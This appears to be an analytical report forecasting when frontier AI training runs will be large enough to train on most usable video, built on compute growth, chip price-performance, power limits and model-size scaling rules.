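Epoch AI calculates price-performance for each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by dividing the total peak speed of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more. A dollar bought about 5.6e11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4e12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth is 1.49 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. The series is so short that the estimate depends on the method, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives 1.4 times a year.

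Price-performance improves mostly when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went on H100s, it rose by only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, delivered 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100. A trend fitted to either half of this period alone would give badly wrong projections for the years to 2035.

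Developers also pay different prices for compute. Google's TPU v6e, a chip of its own design, offers almost six times the H100's speed per dollar. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so that price doesn't include a large profit margin like the one Nvidia charges. Google, which also holds YouTube's video, gets the TPU at that price, but an outside customer wouldn't.

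The number of bit-operations is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second at 16 bits or 2e15 at 8 bits, and both come to 1.6e16 bit-operations a second. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore double the FLOP a developer gets from a chip without changing this measure of price-performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts every chip into a number of H100s by its 8-bit speed, so a forecaster who applies that speed to a 16-bit run will overestimate its FLOP by a factor of two.

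Training also uses only a fraction of the chips' peak speed, called *utilisation*; the rest is lost to moving data, waiting and faults. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. These figures are lower because the model spends much of that time generating attempts, which chips do less efficiently. At 10 per cent utilisation, the Astra calculation would give only 2.3e26 FLOP.

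### The case for continued growth

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will take about 1e29 FLOP to train. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the report, puts the cost of the training clusters at more than $100 billion, while the report itself gives $200 billion. The compute of the largest training run would have to grow 4.6 times a year to go from 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 to 1e29 at the start of 2030. If the projection is for the end of 2030, 3.2 times a year is enough. The report also describes the models of 2030 as having 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Counting from Grok 4, that would be 5e29 FLOP, five times the report's other figure.

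The main argument for the projection is that the trend has lasted since 2010 and faces no clear obstacle before 2030. Developers are already building the next generation of clusters, and their spending plans are consistent with the trend until 2028.

Serving models to users needn't take compute away from training. Epoch AI points out that a developer can train a model with about ten times more compute and then use ten times less to run it, without losing quality. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. It could get the same quality by using 10 for each, which would cut the total from 101 to 20. A company that wants to use its chips well should therefore increase both together.

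The largest run could also grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because it uses only a small share of them. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity in 2025. A similar calculation puts Astra's share at roughly 1 per cent in mid-2026. Astra's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025 and that the total is tripling each year.

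The companies that train frontier models have also been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. OpenAI plans to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. As long as total budgets rise at that pace, the cost of the largest run can grow by a factor of 3.5 a year without crowding out much other spending.

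### Money

That pace depends on investors, who have so far been willing to lend well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion infrastructure plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since lent nearly the whole amount. One deal covers $34.5 billion of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5 per cent interest. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

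This is good evidence that financing won't stop the next round of growth, but weaker evidence about 2030. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the money pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep, so spending can reach a record while supply falls short of demand.

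*Slowdown After 2028* projects how training compute will grow once spending stops rising. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year. The Abilene site could support a training run of about 4e27 FLOP and would cost $22 to $28 billion to build. If costs keep rising at the recent rate of 2.35 times a year, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The paper considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

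A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. After that, with spending flat, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which improves 1.4-fold a year in the analysis. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

Commenters on the forum thought the drop was too steep. One based an estimate on chip manufacturing instead of spending, and expected the output of AI chips to grow 1.3 times a year and their efficiency 1.2 times, so that compute would grow 1.56 times a year. Another noted that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink once demand stopped rising so fast, and that this alone could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 per cent. The reply was that a 60 per cent saving would come only once and would add less compute than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

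Spending is also unlikely to flatten in a single year. Even if it did, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for a time, because each year's new chips would add to those still running. The compute of frontier runs could then grow faster than price-performance if they used more of that stock. So 1.4 is best read as the rate that growth would eventually approach if budgets stopped rising.

### Chip supply

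The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier training compute. If both rates continue, a frontier run's share of the world's chips would double each year. Starting from 1 per cent in mid-2026, it would reach 10 per cent in late 2029 and 40 per cent in late 2031. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the 2024 analysis that also contains the video estimate, assumed that one company could gather between 10 and 40 per cent of the supply for a single run. Chip supply would therefore end fivefold growth around 2030, give or take a year or two.

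Before then, the leading companies may run out of room to grow faster than the world's total AI compute. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20 per cent and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's total triples, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. To keep quadrupling each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

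### The length of a run

Some of the past growth in compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that developers have little reason to train for much longer than nine months.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more computing time but commits the developer to older methods and chips. If algorithms improve 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times, the value of a run of T years is proportional to

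T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T)

This is highest at T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the rates of progress gives a range of 6 to 14 months. If the current trend continues, run length will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Longer runs cost more, so they account for part of the 3.5-fold yearly growth in spending. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length, gives 2.5, the yearly growth in spending on the hardware in use at any one time. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. A developer could avoid this slowdown only by expanding its clusters faster. The limit on run length is soft, because a developer can add new chips partway through a run.

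### Power and building time

The power draw of frontier training runs has grown 2.1-fold each year, and on that trend the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Few power stations produce that much. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

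Sites built or under construction have enough capacity for the next two years of fast growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, Hyperion could complete a run of 1.4e28 FLOP in three and a half months. Frontier runs growing fivefold a year from 1e27 FLOP would reach that size in the second half of 2028. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, the capacity available at the end of 2028 will come mostly from projects under way by the end of 2026.

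Unlike a shortage of power, a pause in training for safety reasons would delay later runs by roughly the length of the pause, if growth then resumed at its old rate. Only a lasting limit on the size of runs would lower the annual growth factor.

### From a company's compute to the budget share

A company's total compute is a poor guide to how much it can use for one training run. If OpenAI had trained for a full year on all the compute it had at the end of 2025, it could have performed about 2e28 FLOP, over twenty times the estimate for Astra. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, three and a half months on Astra's hardware would cost about $1.3 billion, less than 3 per cent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

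Much of the rest goes to serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Research takes most of what remains. Denain and Wu estimate how much of each company's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of the models it released:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
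| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the companies never released. Final runs usually keep their chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP performed is probably higher than their share of the spending.

The budget share depends only on how compute is used within the run, so none of these percentages belongs in it. The 1e27 FLOP already refers to a single run, and multiplying it by 10 per cent for "the part of research that goes to training" would count the same deduction twice.

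Reinforcement learning competes for a training run's compute with *pretraining*, the initial stage in which the model learns from a large dataset and would process the video. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training the original model, which leaves at least 77 per cent of the total for pretraining. Developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, and an even split is a plausible guess for a frontier run today.

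No developer has published what share of a frontier model's pretraining compute goes to video. The joint experiment by Tong and colleagues used equal numbers of text and video tokens, so half is a reasonable central value for a developer that treats video as a main part of pretraining. A developer that treats it as a supplement might use a tenth.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run spent on pretraining | 50% | 50% | 80% |
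| Share of pretraining spent on video | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Budget share | 5% | 25% | About 50% |

The share could rise as text runs short. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. With 100 trillion tokens of good text, the developer would have to repeat each one 14 times. Video is a likely alternative use of the compute, according to the paper. But the compute could also go to reinforcement learning if that keeps improving models, so the central value stays at a quarter and a rising share is a possibility to test.

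### Three paths to 2035

All three paths start from a frontier training run of 1e27 FLOP at the beginning of 2027. On the first, the compute of the frontier run grows fivefold every year. On the second, it grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in chip sales. On the third, it grows fivefold a year through 2028 and 1.4-fold a year after that.

| Start of year | 5 times a year (FLOP) | 2.5 times a year (FLOP) | 5 times, then 1.4 times after 2028 (FLOP) |
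|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1e27 | 1e27 | 1e27 |
| 2028 | 5e27 | 2.5e27 | 5e27 |
| 2029 | 2.5e28 | 6.3e27 | 2.5e28 |
| 2030 | 1.3e29 | 1.6e28 | 3.5e28 |
| 2031 | 6.3e29 | 3.9e28 | 4.9e28 |
| 2032 | 3.1e30 | 9.8e28 | 6.9e28 |
| 2033 | 1.6e31 | 2.4e29 | 9.6e28 |
| 2034 | 7.8e31 | 6.1e29 | 1.3e29 |
| 2035 | 3.9e32 | 1.5e30 | 1.9e29 |

The fivefold path matches Epoch AI's projection for 2030 but is hard to believe for long after that, so it is useful as an upper bound. If a frontier run costs $1.3 billion at the start and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, a run on this path would cost about $50 billion in 2030 and $21 trillion in 2035. By 2033 it would need more AI chips than the whole world has, if supply kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

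On the steady path, where compute grows 2.5 times a year, the run would cost about $6 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2035, which a few companies could conceivably pay. Total chip sales can't keep growing that fast through 2035, because annual spending would have to rise from $1 trillion to over half of the world's present economic output. The run's compute still could, if the run took a growing share of the world's supply. If supply grew only 1.4 times a year after 2028, the run would use roughly a third of the world's AI compute in 2035.

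The steady path overtakes the third path in 2031. Up to 2030, the steady path is the better central case because it is close to the threefold growth of the record since GPT-4 and doesn't require any company to spend $100 billion on a cluster.

The choice of starting point matters most if growth is slow. Starting from Grok 4's published 5e26 FLOP would halve every figure in the table. The frontier run would then reach any given size about five months later if compute grows 5 times a year, nine months later at 2.5 times a year, and two years later at 1.4 times a year.

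## Calculating the crossover date

Under the fixed-size rule, the example requires a frontier run about five times larger than the one assumed for the start of 2027, and under the other two rules, more than a thousand times larger. If frontier runs grow by a constant factor each year, a logarithm converts each multiple into a number of years.

### The formula

Let C₀ be the compute of the frontier run at the start date, g its annual growth factor, and R the size of the frontier run that the video requires. After t years the frontier run has grown to C₀ × g^t, so the crossover comes when

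C₀ × g^t = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln g = ln(R ÷ C₀), and therefore

crossover date = start date + ln(R ÷ C₀) ÷ ln g

R is the size of the whole run, including the compute for everything other than video, so it equals the video compute divided by video's share of the budget. If that share is a quarter, omitting the division makes the projected date ten months too early at fivefold annual growth and eighteen months too early at 2.5-fold annual growth.

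The crossover date depends on the logarithm of R, so a rough value of R can still give a usable date if growth is fast. A tenfold error in R moves the date by 1.4 years when compute grows fivefold a year, by 2.5 years when it grows 2.5-fold, and by almost seven years when it grows 1.4-fold.

### The example, line by line

The start date is the beginning of 2027, when the frontier run is 1e27 FLOP, and video gets a quarter of the run. For a model with 200 billion active parameters:

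- Compute for the video: 6 × 2e11 × 1e15 = 1.2e27 FLOP
- Frontier run needed: 1.2e27 ÷ 0.25 = 4.8e27 FLOP
- Ratio to the starting run: 4.8e27 ÷ 1e27 = 4.8
- Years at fivefold growth: ln 4.8 ÷ ln 5 = 1.57 ÷ 1.61 = 0.97
- Crossover date: December 2027

At 2.5-fold growth, the last division becomes 1.57 ÷ 0.92 = 1.7 years, and the date moves to September 2028.

The video-scaled rule needs 3e29 FLOP for the video and so a frontier run of 1.2e30.

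Under the shared-run rule, video gets a quarter of the run's compute, because pretraining gets half of the compute and video makes up half of pretraining. To include 1e15 video tokens, pretraining must therefore cover 2e15 tokens, which takes 0.3 × (2e15)² = 1.2e30 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Reinforcement learning takes the same amount, for a total of 2.4e30 FLOP. The earlier figure of 4.8e30 applies to a run that consists entirely of pretraining, with video as a quarter of its tokens. Splitting the run between pretraining and reinforcement learning also reduces the amount of other data the developer needs from 3 quadrillion tokens to 1 quadrillion.

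In the tables below, "early" means January to April, "mid" means May to August and "late" means September to December.

| Model-size rule | Frontier run needed (FLOP) | Ratio to 1e27 | Crossover at 5 times a year | Crossover at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 200 billion parameters | 4.8e27 | 4.8 | Late 2027 (1.0 years) | Late 2028 (1.7 years) |
| Video-scaled, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2e30 | 1,200 | Mid-2031 (4.4 years) | Late 2034 (7.7 years) |
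| Shared run, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.4e30 | 2,400 | Late 2031 (4.8 years) | Mid-2035 (8.5 years) |

A forecaster could instead start from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assume that the whole run is pretraining, with half of it devoted to video. The starting run and the required run are then both half as large, so the ratios and waiting times stay the same and every date comes eighteen months earlier. At fivefold growth, the fixed-size model crosses in mid-2026, the video-scaled model in late 2029 and the shared run in spring 2030. At 2.5-fold growth, the fixed-size model crosses in early 2027 and the video-scaled model in early 2033.

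The fivefold version of that forecast is already too high. It requires a frontier run of 2.4e27 FLOP by mid-2026, whereas the informal estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9e26, or about 1.8e27 if OpenAI trained at 8-bit precision. The forecast also leaves no compute for reinforcement learning. The later start is better, and it moves the video-scaled date from just before 2030 to well after 2030.

### Better compression and a growing stock

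So far R has stayed constant. If better tokenizers divide the number of tokens by a factor c each year, R falls while the frontier run grows. For a model of fixed size, R is proportional to the number of tokens, so the crossover condition becomes

C₀ × g^t = R ÷ c^t

and the denominator of the formula becomes ln g + ln c. Under the other two rules, R is proportional to the square of the tokens. It falls by c² a year, and the denominator becomes ln g + 2 ln c.

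A growing video stock has the opposite effect if the target is a fixed share of it. If the stock multiplies by s each year, so does the number of tokens. The general formula is

years to crossover = ln(R ÷ C₀) ÷ [ln g + k × (ln c − ln s)]

where k is 1 for a fixed-size model and 2 for the other two rules. If experiments on video settle on some other exponent b for the growth of tokens with compute, k is 1 ÷ b.

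R must be calculated for the video and the tokenizer as they are at the start date. A forecaster who calculates R using the 100 tokens a second expected in 2030, and then also adds the yearly gain, counts the same improvement twice.

The table covers three cases: no gain, the central gain of 1.25 times a year, and a faster gain of 1.5 times a year. The third growth path has to be calculated in two stages. If the crossover doesn't come before the start of 2029, the calculation restarts from the 2.5e28 FLOP reached by then, with growth of 1.4 times a year and R reduced by two years of gains.

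| Rule and growth of the frontier run | No gain | 1.25 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 5 times | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Fixed size, 2.5 times | Late 2028 | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 |
| Video-scaled, 5 times | Mid-2031 | Mid-2030 | Late 2029 |
| Video-scaled, 2.5 times | Late 2034 | Early 2032 | Early 2031 |
| Video-scaled, 5 then 1.4 times | Mid-2040 | Late 2032 | Late 2030 |
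| Shared run, 5 times | Late 2031 | Late 2030 | Early 2030 |
| Shared run, 2.5 times | Mid-2035 | Late 2032 | Mid-2031 |
| Shared run, 5 then 1.4 times | Mid-2042 | Late 2033 | Mid-2031 |

The fixed-size dates hardly move because the gains have so little time to build up. The quadratic rules benefit most when compute grows slowly. Once the frontier run's compute is growing only 1.4 times a year, a yearly gain of 1.25 times contributes more than compute growth, because under these rules the gain is squared, giving 1.56.

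Only one of the quadratic dates falls before 2030, by less than a month, and it depends on a doubtful assumption. With a gain of 1.5 times a year, the token rate would fall from 200 to about 61 a second by December 2029. That rate is below the low estimate for 2026, and the developer would have to reach it without discarding more of the video.

Suppose instead that tokenizers don't improve, and the target is 40 per cent of a stock that grows by 20 per cent a year. If the frontier run grows fivefold a year, this delays the fixed-size date by about six weeks and the video-scaled date by fifteen months, to late 2032. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the video-scaled date is delayed by five years, to late 2039. If it grows only 1.4-fold a year, a developer following the video-scaled rule never catches up, because the compute required grows 1.44-fold (1.2²) a year.

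Compression gains and stock growth nearly cancel at their central values. If the stock of video grows 1.2-fold a year and tokenizer compression improves 1.25-fold a year, the number of tokens falls by 4 per cent a year. The dates calculated with no gain are therefore also roughly right for someone who expects both trends.

### Dates at other token rates

The next table varies the token rate, with the 5 trillion seconds and the quarter share unchanged and no yearly gain. Twenty tokens a second is close to Epoch AI's 22, and 10,000 is close to what a fixed grid produces from 720p video. Both are extremes, outside the range of 70 to 2,000 that seems plausible for a general-purpose model in late 2026. Dates before 2030 are in bold.

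| Tokens per second | Model-size rule | Frontier run needed (FLOP) | 5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 5 times, then 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fixed size | 4.8e26 | **Already passed** | **Already passed** | **Already passed** |
| 20 | Video-scaled | 1.2e28 | **Mid-2028** | **Late 2029** | **Mid-2028** |
| 20 | Shared run | 2.4e28 | **Late 2028** | Mid-2030 | **Late 2028** |
| 200 | Fixed size | 4.8e27 | **Late 2027** | **Late 2028** | **Late 2027** |
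| 200 | Video-scaled | 1.2e30 | Mid-2031 | Late 2034 | 2040s or later |
| 200 | Shared run | 2.4e30 | Late 2031 | Mid-2035 | 2040s or later |
| 10,000 | Fixed size | 2.4e29 | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 | Late 2035 |
| 10,000 | Video-scaled | 3e33 | Early 2036 | 2040s or later | 2040s or later |
| 10,000 | Shared run | 6e33 | Late 2036 | 2040s or later | 2040s or later |

At 20 tokens per second of video, nearly every combination of assumptions reaches the crossover before 2030, and training the fixed-size model takes no more compute than training Grok 4 did. No combination reaches the crossover before 2030 at 10,000 tokens a second. The quadratic dates at that higher rate are arithmetic results rather than forecasts, because the video-scaled model would have 2.5 quadrillion parameters and no growth path is credible for long enough to reach that size.

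### Model sizes between the extremes

At the central token rate, the crossover date is years before 2030 for the fixed-size model and after 2030 for the compute-optimal models. A model with 400 tokens per parameter, the ratio in recent open-weight models, falls between them and needs a frontier run of 6e28 FLOP. Its crossover date is mid-2029 at fivefold growth and mid-2031 at 2.5-fold growth.

Sparse models have a similar compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but for a different reason. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), an analysis posted on LessWrong, starts from about 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Meta's Llama 3 report implies for a dense model at 4e25 FLOP. Another paper found that the best ratio is three times higher for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters and six times higher for one that uses a thirtieth, so the analysis estimates 120 and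 240 tokens per active parameter.

At 240 tokens per active parameter, the coefficient in the quadratic formula falls from 0.3 to 6 ÷ 240 = 0.025. Training on the video then takes a model with 4.2 trillion active parameters and 2.5e28 FLOP, so the frontier run has to reach 1e29 FLOP. It reaches that size in late 2029 if compute grows fivefold a year, and at the beginning of 2032 if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The shared run needs 2e29 FLOP, which moves the crossover to early 2030 or late 2032.

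The ratio of 240 combines separate results on text, and nobody has tested it on video at or near this scale. A commenter on the analysis argued that the best ratio keeps rising with compute, which would make the dates earlier. Nesov replied that the paper behind this claim extrapolates from experiments of at most 3e21 FLOP.

The same analysis forecasts pretraining compute year by year, which can replace a constant growth factor. Nesov estimates that one company could devote 1 gigawatt of electrical power to pretraining a model released in 2027, 3 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 in 2029. Three months of training at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation would then give 6e27, 2e28 and 8e28 FLOP. Growth slows after that, with compute reaching 1e29 FLOP in 2030 and 2.2e29 in 2031. Compute grows by an average of 2.8 times a year over the five years from 2026, but most of this proportional growth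 comes before 2030.

These figures cover only pretraining, so half of the compute in each goes to video. The fixed-size model needs 2.4e27 FLOP of pretraining, which the 2027 model exceeds. The sparse video-scaled model needs 5e28 FLOP, which becomes available in 2029. The dense one needs 6e29 FLOP, which is still unavailable in 2031.

The 2029 date depends heavily on 8-bit training. The forecast for that year assumes training on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16. A 16-bit run on the same hardware would reach only about 1.8e28 of the required 5e28 FLOP.

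In Nesov's forecast, the 2030 model would ideally train on 2 quadrillion tokens, ten times the unique data the analysis assumes is available. The video in the example would supply half of those tokens if a video token were worth as much as a text token, but that assumption overstates video's value.

### The limit on runs in 2030

Epoch AI derived its two figures for the largest training run of 2030 in different ways. *AI in 2030* extends the historical trend to reach 1e29 FLOP, while the 2024 analysis estimates 2e29 FLOP from separate limits on power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel through a cluster.

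If training compute grows fivefold a year from 1e27 FLOP at the start of 2027, it reaches 1.3e29 FLOP at the start of 2030, which is between the two figures. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025 instead gives 7e29 FLOP, at least three times what either figure supports. That older starting point puts the crossover for the video-scaled model in late 2029, but the model would require a run of 6e29 FLOP, which also exceeds both figures.

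Epoch AI estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Chip production would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, with a central estimate of 9e29. Delays inside the cluster would become a barrier only somewhere between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, because a model has to process its batches of data one after another and a larger model takes longer on each. The sparse model's 1e29 FLOP is well within the range for power and at the bottom of the range for chips. The dense video-scaled model's 1.2e30 would be possible only if power and chip supply both exceeded their central estimates, and the dense shared run's 2.4e30 is above the whole range for power.

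Epoch AI expects a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 to draw about 6 gigawatts. At the same efficiency and duration, the video-scaled run of 1.2e30 FLOP would draw about 36 gigawatts. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with the power industry's research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecasts 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030 and considers more than 100 gigawatts plausible for all the world's AI data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a leading machine in 2030 with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power draw of 9 gigawatts, about a quarter of what the video-scaled run would need.

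If growth slows at the limit, the dates beyond it will be later. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest cluster reaches $200 billion by 2030 and then grows by only 20 per cent a year. With price-performance still improving 1.49-fold a year, compute would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. The table applies that slower growth once the fivefold path reaches either figure.

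| Case at 200 tokens a second | Frontier run needed (FLOP) | Fivefold growth throughout | Growth slows at 2e29 | Growth slows at 1e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 200 billion parameters | 4.8e27 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Video-scaled, 240 tokens per active parameter | 1e29 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| Video-scaled, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2e30 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2033 | Early 2034 |
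| Shared run, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.4e30 | Late 2031 | Mid-2034 | Early 2035 |

The two dates before 2030 still hold, though the second barely does, because its run is exactly as large as the lower limit. The second date would not hold in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which disappointing progress limits the largest cluster to $30 billion. If $200 billion buys a run of 2e29 FLOP, $30 billion buys about 3e28, and hardware improvements would take until about 2033 to make up the difference. The fixed-size model would still cross over by its projected date. Even in the aggressive scenario, a $1 trillion cluster in 2030 would provide about 1e30 FLOP, slightly too little for the dense video-scaled model.

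Growth in compute could also slow before it reaches any physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps, waiting to see what each one earns, and that the steps are getting longer. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. The paper estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At that rate, the first company to have a trillion dollars' worth of compute would get there around 2035 instead of 2030, with average growth of 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

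The argument concerns a company's total compute, but a developer can expand its largest run faster than that for a while by giving the run a larger share. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training runs for another one to two years. The late-2029 date for the sparse model requires fivefold growth to last almost three years from the start of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, faster than 2.5-fold but well short of fivefold. At that rate, the sparse model would reach the crossover in late 2030.

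The dense video-scaled run would also cost much less at the later date, because hardware would have had three more years to improve. If a run of 1e27 FLOP costs $1.3 billion at the start of 2027, the video-scaled run would cost about $270 billion in mid-2031 on the fivefold path and about $70 billion in late 2034 on the 2.5-fold path.

### What the early date for a fixed-size model means

The fixed-size model's date, late 2027 or late 2028, is the most secure in these tables because it requires a relatively small training run. A run of 4.8e27 FLOP would cost roughly $4 billion at the prices expected in late 2027, including about $1 billion for training on the video. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Several developers could plausibly afford such a run before 2030, even if growth is slower than expected.

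However, 200 billion active parameters is probably small for a frontier model. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 1.3 trillion. Training a model of that size on the video would take 7.8e27 FLOP and require a frontier run of 3.1e28 FLOP, which moves the crossover to early 2029 at fivefold growth and late 2030 at 2.5-fold growth. If developers keep enlarging their models, each token of video will take more compute and the crossover will come later still. The late-2027 date therefore applies to a developer willing to train a smaller model than it could.

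The date also doesn't show that such a model would learn much from all of the video. The driving experiments by Besnier and colleagues suggest that when a model is this small relative to its data, its performance levels off early. The developer might get better results by training a larger model on a fraction of the footage.

Limited access to video could delay the run longer than cost does. A developer who could collect only a tenth of the usable footage, 0.5 trillion seconds, would need a frontier run of 4.8e26 FLOP, about what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. But that much footage is only 4 per cent of the estimated stock, far too little to count as a large share.

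## Which assumptions move the date most

Some inputs can be badly wrong and hardly move the crossover date, while a modest error in others moves it by years. If the frontier run grows by a constant factor g a year, an input that is off by a factor e moves the date by

shift in years = k × ln e ÷ ln g

Here k is the power to which the input enters the required compute, which for the number of tokens is 1 or 2 depending on the model-size rule. A tenfold error in tokens then has these effects:

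| Annual growth of the frontier run | Compute proportional to tokens | Compute proportional to tokens squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.4 times | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |

A twofold error moves the date by three-tenths as much as a tenfold one.

### Varying one input at a time

The base case for ranking the assumptions is a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter, which lies between the extreme model-size rules. If the training data includes 5 trillion seconds of video at 200 tokens per second, and video takes a quarter of the compute budget, the frontier run must reach 6e28 FLOP. Frontier runs would reach that size in mid-2031 if they grew 2.5-fold a year from 1e27 FLOP at the start of 2027.

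Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. The last column gives the value of that input that would bring the date forward to the start of 2030, when the frontier run would be 1.6e28 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute required in the base case.

| Input | Range | Crossover dates | Spread (years) | Value needed for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token rate | 70 to 2,000 a second | Early 2029 to mid-2036 | 7.3 | 102 |
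| Model-size rule | Fixed at 200 billion parameters, to shared run at 20 tokens per parameter | Late 2028 to mid-2035 | 6.8 | 650 billion parameters |
| Growth path | 5 times a year, to 2.5 times through 2028 and 1.4 times after | Mid-2029 to late 2035 | 6.2 | 3.9 times a year |
| Usable share | 20% to 80% | Late 2029 to late 2032 | 3.0 | 20% |
| Budget share | 50% to 5% | Late 2030 to early 2033 | 2.5 | 96% |
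| Yearly tokenizer gain | 1.5 times to none | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 2.1 | 1.25 times |
| Starting compute | 2e27 to 5e26 FLOP | Late 2030 to early 2032 | 1.5 | 3.8e27 FLOP |
| Video stock | 10 to 20 trillion seconds | Early 2031 to mid-2032 | 1.5 | 6 trillion |
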